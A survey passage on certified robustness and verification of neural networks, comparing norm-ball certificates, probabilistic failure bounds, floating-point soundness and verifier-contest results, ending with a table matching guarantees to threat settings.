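For evaluation before release, Mangal and colleagues prove that

verified robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack,

for every attack that moves each input by at most ε. Write f for the network and t for the true label. If x counts towards verified robust accuracy, then f(x) = t(x) and f keeps its class throughout the ball. For any change δ in the ball,

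f(x + δ) = f(x) = t(x) = t(x + δ),

so the network is still correct after the attack. This holds for every image that counts, and averaging over images gives the bound.

With ten equally common classes, the constant classifier's verified robust accuracy is only 10%, the same as its accuracy under attack. (The theorem is printed with a strict inequality, but the proof gives "≤", and this example shows that the two sides can be equal.) Cullen and colleagues' first objection is therefore a good reason not to judge a model by its certified radii alone, but verified robust accuracy already accounts for it.

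The last equality in the proof, t(x) = t(x + δ), is an assumption that the true label does not change inside the ball. Mangal and colleagues also assume that images with different labels lie at least 2ε apart, but this follows from the first assumption, since an input in both images' balls would need two labels.

Even if the images in a dataset are well separated, the true label can still change within a norm ball, because the ball can contain altered images that are not in the dataset.

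The theorem also concerns the true average over a distribution, whereas researchers measure the average on a sample. Mangal and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to relate the two. The standard-width CIFAR-10 network described earlier has a verified robust accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true verified robust accuracy is at least 64.8% with 95% confidence, provided that nobody used those images to choose the training settings and that future images come from the same distribution.

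Even this bound doesn't stop an attacker who can choose which image to alter. For the same network, 27.4% of test images are either misclassified already or have a counterexample in the ball. Ten random images have about a 96% chance of including at least one of these. A lower bound on average accuracy suits an operator who expects many attacks on ordinary inputs, but it is much less reassuring for a content filter, where an attacker may need only one success.

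Combining several certified models may not help much either. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared six certified training methods on MNIST at radius 0.3. None of the six resulting networks could be certified on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been zero.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the assumption about true labels on MNIST by looking for small changes that make people see a different digit. Their program searched for the closest training image of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original image to resemble it. They also made some changes by hand. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the people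 who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

| L-infinity radius | Method | Attempts that changed people's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

They then tested a network with a verified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the images altered by hand, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The errors occurred because the certificates were valid, which guaranteed that the network would still label an image as a 3 after it had been changed into a 5.

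A radius of 0.4 is unusually large, but 0.3 is standard on MNIST. The best network in Mao and colleagues' comparison has a verified robust accuracy of 93.95% at that radius. If 26% of test images can be turned into another digit within the ball, at least 20% of all test images are both certified and alterable. The network's accuracy under such an attack would then be at most 80%, well below the supposed lower bound of 93.95%.

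Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks with more norm-ball robustness matched human labels less often on these images. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended networks.

They argue that the norm is the problem. An ideal distance would place every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could classify images perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as solving the original task. With an ordinary norm, some harmless changes are larger than some changes that alter the label, so no single ε can include every harmless change and exclude every label-altering one.

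This limits how much raising ε can strengthen the guarantee. It does not refute Mangal and colleagues' claim that local robustness is a minimal requirement, because they ask for it only where ε is small enough to preserve the true label.

### Radii that are too small

Natural photographs have the reverse problem, because the radii are small compared with changes known to alter the true label. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of L2 length 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using one of length 22. Hu and colleagues report ImageNet results at L2 radii of 1 and 36/255 (about 0.14). The examples give no reason to doubt that true labels are stable at those radii.

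However, the balls also leave out many changes that nobody could see. Changing half of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image by one colour step gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.08, which is outside the larger ball. Cullen and colleagues are right about radii like these, because an attacker can make an invisible change that the certificate doesn't cover.

The objection is weaker for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to eight steps. The difficulty there is accuracy, since the networks described earlier have a verified robust accuracy below 40%.

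Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that the best deterministic results on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 had risen by more than half within a few years. More training data also helps, but Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the data added only about 5% to verified robust accuracy, and they doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

### Attacks outside the ball

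An attacker also doesn't have to keep changes small in any norm. A certificate in one norm can be converted to others, but the converted guarantee is often very weak. Mangal and colleagues list attacks that no small ball covers, including eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a car misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A 20 × 20-pixel sticker that shifts every colour value under it by half its range covers less than 1% of an ImageNet photograph, but the change has an L2 norm of about 17.

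Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider the norm-bounded attacker too weak, because real attackers are not confined to a ball, and also too strong, because few real attackers can set every pixel exactly. Mangal and colleagues reply in part that robustness inside the ball tends to bring robustness outside it, but empirical results on this are mixed.

Mao and colleagues tested networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions that were absent from the training data. On CIFAR-10, certified training made networks more robust to blur, noise and pixelation than ordinary training did, but less robust to changes in brightness and contrast. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full range changes every pixel value by about 25/255, which is far outside the usual balls. On MNIST, certified training helped with most corruptions but again failed on brightness. Verified robust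 accuracy did not reliably predict how networks ranked on corrupted images, so it cannot be used as a general score for robustness.

Certificates also get weaker on unusual inputs. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) reports that networks certified by randomized smoothing lost up to 56% of their certified robustness on CIFAR-10 images with corruptions that mainly affect broad patterns rather than fine detail. A bound measured on clean test images therefore may not hold in fog or poor light.

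Training for several norms at once seems to widen the benefit. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) describes a method that improved robustness to geometric changes and patches on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The patch result is closer to what a security engineer needs, because attackers use patches. Blur and noise happen by chance, so resistance to them is only weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who looks for the worst case.

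Certified training also has a drawback inside the norm ball. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 in different ways. In the table, adversarial training means EDAC, a strong recent version, and certified training means MTL-IBP.

| L-infinity radius | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% |
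| 2/255 | Certified | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

The zeros mean that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The adversarially trained networks are more accurate than the certified networks, both on unaltered images and under the known attacks. At 8/255, a new attack would have to lower the adversarially trained network's 42.48% by more than seven points to bring it below the certified network's guaranteed 35.41%. Many defences have suffered such drops, but adversarial training has held up better than most. An operator who chooses the certified network gives up almost 25 points of accuracy on unaltered images to guard against such an attack.

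### What users take "guarantee" to mean

Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater", in which certificates make people feel safe without making them safer. Their evidence comes from studies of how people understand differential privacy, another technology with mathematical guarantees, and they cite no study of people using robustness certificates. The concern is plausible, since a product description can easily omit the conditions that a research paper places on a certificate, but nobody has measured the effect. Cullen and colleagues also argue that publishing certificates may give attackers useful information. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping certificates internal.

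Experts can be misled too. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Tobler and colleagues also found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an established method for Lipschitz networks. In one case, the flawed code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images, but attacks found adversarial examples within the certified radius for more than the remaining 1.58%.

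Programs usually estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Methods that approach from above avoid this error. Rounding also causes errors, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that verifiers that are sound in theory are in general not sound for the network as deployed.

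There is little practical experience to counter these worries. Mangal and colleagues noted that few practitioners used certified defences. Two years later, Cullen and colleagues still rated the technology's readiness as low and added that practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification schemes. Brau and colleagues' tutorial of October 2026 covers research on medical image segmentation and text but describes no deployed system that relies on certificates.

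### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their papers' titles suggest. Both can accept that a certificate guarantees that input changes of at most ε won't alter a prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. They disagree mainly about how much this guarantee limits an attacker, and this can be measured.

The most useful experiment would be an open contest comparing an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and a certified one that checks inputs at the time of use. Attackers could make any change that didn't alter how people label the input, and the organisers would record how much effort each successful attack took and how many legitimate inputs each system refused. If attackers fooled the certified system as easily as the adversarially trained one, Cullen and colleagues would be right in practice, even if the certificates were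 sound. If attackers had to make changes that were conspicuous or took much more effort, Mangal and colleagues' minimal requirement would have been worth meeting.

Researchers could answer some smaller questions sooner. They could repeat Tramèr and colleagues' labelling study on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to check whether the true label is stable there, and publish how often certified answers are wrong. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which networks tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. If that holds widely, a certificate is some evidence that an answer is correct as well as stable. Verified robust accuracy can't show this because it leaves out certified answers that are wrong.

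## Whether a probability can replace a proof

Whether a bound on the failure rate can replace a proof depends on who or what produces the inputs, how well we know their distribution and how rare failures must be. It also depends on how much assurance a proof gives in practice, since verifiers have bugs and mostly analyse an idealised version of the network.

### Attackers and chance

Suppose a network fails on one in a million of the points in a ball around an image. Random noise would make it fail about once in a million tries. But an attacker who knows the network's weights can compute which change raises the network's error fastest, make a small change of that kind and repeat this 10 or 20 times. Standard attacks work this way, and they often reach a failing point even if such points fill almost none of the ball.

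A bound on the failure rate limits an attacker who can only guess. If the failure rate in the ball is at most κ, then at least one of n random tries succeeds with probability at most nκ. For 100 tries and a rate of one in a million, that is at most 0.01%. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who sees the network's scores, because they can keep the changes that lower the score of the right class and build on them.

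In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how closely robustness to attack and robustness to random changes are related. They trained 229 networks on seven image datasets, using ten architectures and 13 training methods. For each network they recorded accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under attack, and how often random changes caused errors. The table gives some of their results for one architecture on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the average share of random changes, drawn uniformly from an L-infinity ball, that leave the predicted class correct. A radius of 0.03 is about 8/255, and 0.12 is about 31/255.

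| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under strong attack | Changes survived, radius 0.03 | Changes survived, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise on each image | 94.17% | about 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.91% | about 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Adversarial, standard | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| Adversarial, new variant | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% |
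| Hybrid | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

The hybrid method uses attacks to find a failing point surrounded by as large a region of failures as possible, then trains the network on that point.

The first three networks withstand at least 97% of random changes at the smaller radius, yet a strong attack defeats them on almost every image. A low failure rate under random changes is therefore no evidence of security against an attacker. Results from a weaker attack can also mislead. With Robey and colleagues' method, the network kept 33.45% accuracy against one 20-step attack but 0% against another.

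Adversarial training, by contrast, scores best on both kinds of robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it also provides robustness to random perturbations "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods that target only those perturbations.

That conclusion depends on which images Zhang and colleagues count. The last two columns leave out every image that the network misclassifies before any noise is added, and networks trained with standard adversarial training misclassify more of these. Zhang and colleagues leave them out on purpose, because they see no value in a network that is consistently wrong. But for an operator, an error matters whether or not noise caused it. Multiplying each share by the network's accuracy gives a rough success rate over all noisy images. At radius 0.03, this rate is 93% for both ordinary training and training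 with uniform noise, but only 84% for standard adversarial training. At radius 0.12, standard adversarial training does best at 80%, compared with 66% for uniform noise and 45% for ordinary training.

An engineer who expects faint random noise and no attacker would do better to train on noisy images, which also took a tenth as long as adversarial training. Against strong noise, adversarial training is worth the extra training time even if nobody attacks.

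A probabilistic guarantee is much more robust to an attacker when the operator controls the randomness. If a model draws a new random value z for each answer, the attacker can choose the input x but not z. A bound of ε on the failure probability for every x therefore still holds. The attacker can only retry, and the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is at most nε.

Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee from randomized smoothing, in which the operator draws random noise to certify an input. At a confidence level of 99.9%, the certifier may wrongly certify an input up to 0.1% of the time. If it draws new noise for each request, an attacker who submits the same input 1,000 times could get at least one wrong certificate with probability up to 63%. A public service would need a higher confidence level or a limit on attempts.

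### When real inputs follow a different distribution

A certified failure rate κ holds for the distribution that the certifier assumed. If no event's probability differs by more than d between that distribution and the real one, the real failure rate is at most κ + d. With κ at one in a million and d at 1%, that bound is just over 1%. Certifying a tiny κ is therefore mostly wasted effort unless d is known to be about as small.

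Zhang and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 networks with three types of noise. The table gives the share of random changes that cause an error at a nominal radius of 0.12.

| Training | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Uniform noise on each image | 29.5% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| Gaussian noise on each image | 14.7% | 29.5% | 30.6% |
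| Adversarial, standard | 5.2% | 8.5% | 8.7% |

A certifier who drew uniform noise could correctly certify that the second network fails less than 30% of the time, but under Gaussian noise it fails on half of the changes. Part of the gap may come from the size of the noise, since the same nominal radius can produce changes of different sizes. But an engineer who measures a sensor's noise and gets its size about right can still be misled in this way if they assume the wrong shape for its distribution.

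Specifications that cover a whole set of distributions, like those of Berrada and colleagues, partly answer this objection. The two-input network with scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how strict they are. It fails on 1/12 of the area of the ball of radius 0.6 around (1, 0.5). Suppose the engineer doesn't trust the uniform distribution but is sure that no point is more than c times as likely as it would be under that distribution. The failure rate is then at most c/12, and some distribution in the set reaches that limit. The limit is 16.7% for c = 2, and it stays within a tolerance of 10% only up to c = 1.2.

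At c = 12, a distribution in the set can put all its probability on the failing strip, so the limit is 100%. If the set contains every distribution on the region, the network can meet a tolerance below 100% only if no input fails. A deterministic guarantee is therefore the extreme case of a probabilistic one, with no assumptions about how likely each input is.

Someone still has to choose c, and data from normal operation won't show which value is right when a sensor breaks. Proofs have a milder version of this problem, because they hold for every distribution on the input region but don't cover inputs outside it.

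Unlike a proof, a probabilistic certificate needs a confidence level and a tolerance, and Mu and Lim point out that someone has to justify the tolerance.

### How rare a failure has to be

European and US aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of large passenger aircraft to be extremely improbable, which their guidance defines as about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Medicine has no equivalent figure. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, leaves each manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk.

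Demonstrating the aviation figure from experience alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Simulation is faster, but the number of encounters usually simulated is far too small. Early versions of ACAS Xu used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had failed, that would show, with the same confidence, only that failures occur in fewer than two in a million encounters.

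More computing power could close much of this gap for small networks. If a network gives advice once a second and any wrong advice would be catastrophic, its failure rate per piece of advice has to be below about 3 in 10 trillion. Showing this by sampling takes 11 trillion samples. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so one modern graphics processor could run that many samples in hours. The same test would take centuries for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which needs about 15 billion multiplications per image.

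Getting the distribution right is the harder problem. A simulator that misjudges the probability of a dangerous encounter by one in a million cannot support a claimed probability of 3 in 10 trillion, however many samples it produces.

A 95% confidence level is also low for such a target, but reducing the chance of a wrong certificate from 5% to one in a billion takes only about seven times as many samples.

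Proofs are most useful here because a region without counterexamples contributes nothing to the failure rate under any distribution. If a verifier can't finish, sampling can bound the failure rate in the pieces it left undecided. Suppose the verifier proves the property on pieces that hold 99.5% of the region's probability. To show that the overall failure rate is below one in a billion, we then need to show that the rate within the remaining 0.5% is below one in five million. That takes 15 million samples without a failure, drawn only from the undecided pieces, instead of three billion from the whole region.

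Proofs get harder as networks grow, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner of the 2026 verification contest proved all 18 instances for a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, since some of the 18 instances change only a few pixels and the transformer benchmark leaves out the easy cases.

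### Real numbers and rounded ones

Boetius and colleagues prefer deterministic bounds because an unlucky draw cannot invalidate them. Rounding can.

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. The output can therefore depend on the order of additions. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order can change with the hardware, the software libraries and the number of inputs processed together, and on some machines it varies from run to run.

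Floating-point rounding can break a property that holds for real numbers, even in a one-line function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of sigmoid functions because it takes less computation. In real numbers, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A proof for real numbers that SoftSign is monotonic would therefore not hold for the program, although a drop this small would rarely matter.

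Good verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds contain the exact real-number output. *No Soundness in the Real World* calls this property theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires the bounds to contain every output the deployed program can produce. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't achieve this, because the deployed network still rounds.

Researchers modified an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy by adding hidden components that corrupt its answers only when the computer uses a certain precision or adds numbers in a certain order. One modified network kept its 98.11% accuracy when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but had 0.11% accuracy when the same processor and software handled one image at a time.

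The researchers tested networks of this kind on eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. Three of the networks had components sensitive to the order of additions. All eight verifiers identified the easiest of these as unsafe, and four also identified the second. None identified the hardest one or the network that is sensitive to precision. The hardest one never misbehaved in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, but a practically sound verifier would have to cover environments in which it does.

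These networks were built to deceive, so the result matters most when the supplier of a network might be dishonest. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly and changes the class only where the margin is close to zero. An engineer could allow for this by requiring a proven margin larger than the maximum rounding error, but would need a reliable limit on that error for the machine in use.

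The researchers offer no practically sound verifier. They expect that such a verifier would need a computer that always performs the same operations in the same order, and would have to match the computer's order, precision and rounding exactly. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, is another option.

Sampling has an advantage here because the certifier can run the deployed program on the machine that will use it, so the tests include the effects of rounding. Running a handful of test images one at a time would have revealed the failure in the network whose accuracy fell to 0.11%. Running the same images in batches of ten would not have, so the samples have to be run with the settings used in deployment.

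### Verifying the code

A more direct approach is to verify the network's code. General-purpose software verifiers analyse C programs, including their floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3% and no verdict on the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. They also lacked full support for C's standard mathematical functions, but supplying those functions as explicit code barely helped.

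Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of this benchmark, so further progress is possible. The new version had a smaller effect and is now part of the annual competition for software verifiers. For now, a user of VNN-LIB 2.0 can declare that a network uses floating-point numbers, but will struggle to find a tool that can verify a realistic network under that assumption.

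### Counterexamples at the edge of the region

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a counterexample to miss the specification's constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct.

In the two-input network, x₂ is at least 0.00005 throughout the ball of radius 0.49995 around (1, 0.5), so the margin is at least 0.0001 and the property holds. At (1, −0.00005), which lies only 0.0001 outside the ball, the network predicts the other class. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could report a proof and another could return this point as a counterexample, and both would be right. The tolerance in effect enlarges the input region, so the two tools would have solved different problems.

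In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. The organisers ran the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and ignored the output the tool had reported. If the computed output violated the property, again with no tolerance, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had reported a proof lost points.

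The organisers put a counterexample in a separate class if its output fell short of violating the property by at most 0.0001. The tool that reported it still received full points, because its arithmetic might differ slightly from the organisers', but tools that had reported a proof also kept their points. Contradictory answers can therefore still both score, but only in this class, where the organisers no longer treat the counterexample as conclusive. The organisers' own run also involves rounding, so a different version of the program could reclassify some of these cases.

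### Wrong verdicts

Bugs in the verifier are a separate risk, and benchmarks with known answers are the best way to find them. SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks, each built from a logic formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. Each network input can range from 0 to 1. The second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the first output reaches 1 only if those values solve the formula. A counterexample is an input for which the first output reaches 1 and the second is not positive, so it must be a solution to the formula. It is therefore known in advance whether each network has a counterexample.

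Four tools, including the overall winner α,β-CROWN, got all 100 right in 2026. CORA incurred one penalty and SuperSimple incurred 14.

SoundnessBench has 60 instances, some with counterexamples designed to escape standard searches. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard search, found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 and was penalized on one instance, its only penalty in the main track. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

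The contest penalises missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and the published counts don't separate them. Agate had the most penalties, 955, which its author blames at least partly on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, most of them on the sentence classifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

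SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimisation, reported "proved" for 115 ACAS Xu instances without a penalty, but it received two penalties on the road-scene generators. Given its method, false proofs are a likely cause, though the results don't confirm this. Reporting a sampling result with a failure rate and confidence level would have been more honest than reporting an unqualified "proved".

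α,β-CROWN was penalized for only one of more than 3,000 answers, which suggests that it is very reliable. Its true error rate could be higher, though, because a false proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. For example, ACT finished tenth of 13 tools but reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample. The benchmark leaves out images on which an attack succeeded, so its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT received full marks for its 200 proofs, which may all be correct, but the contest had no way to check them.

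The organisers' long-term answer is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. NeuralSAT's developers have published work on this. Checked proofs would remove most of the risk from bugs, but they would still be about real numbers unless they also modelled the deployed arithmetic. Sampling code is much simpler and has fewer places for bugs, because it only has to draw inputs, run the network and count failures.

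### Which guarantee fits which situation

The sizes in the table are rough, because a network's architecture and training can matter more than its number of parameters.

| Source of inputs | Output | Network | Guarantee that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker alters them | fixed | up to a few million parameters, trained for certification | proof for the whole region | the attacker searches for any input that fails |
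| Attacker alters them | fixed | too large for a verifier | randomized smoothing, with a confidence level that allows for repeated attempts | the certifier only has to run the network, and the operator draws the noise |
| Chance | fixed | small, with few inputs | proof over the operating range, or bounds from splitting if some inputs fail | a proof needs no assumed distribution, and splitting is affordable with few inputs |
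| Chance | fixed | large | failure rate from random samples on the deployed system | the number of samples doesn't grow with the network, and the test includes rounding |
| Chance, with failures rarer than one in a billion | fixed | small | proof for most of the region, samples from the rest | sampling alone needs billions of runs and an extremely accurate distribution |
| Attacker chooses them | random | small | bound on the model's own randomness for every input in the region | the attacker can choose the input but not the random draw |
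| Ordinary users | random | language model | confidence interval over prompts drawn from real use | nobody can check every prompt, and the result holds only while use stays similar |
| Attacker chooses them | random | language model | none that covers all prompts | current verifiers handle one prompt at a time, and the attacker can write another |
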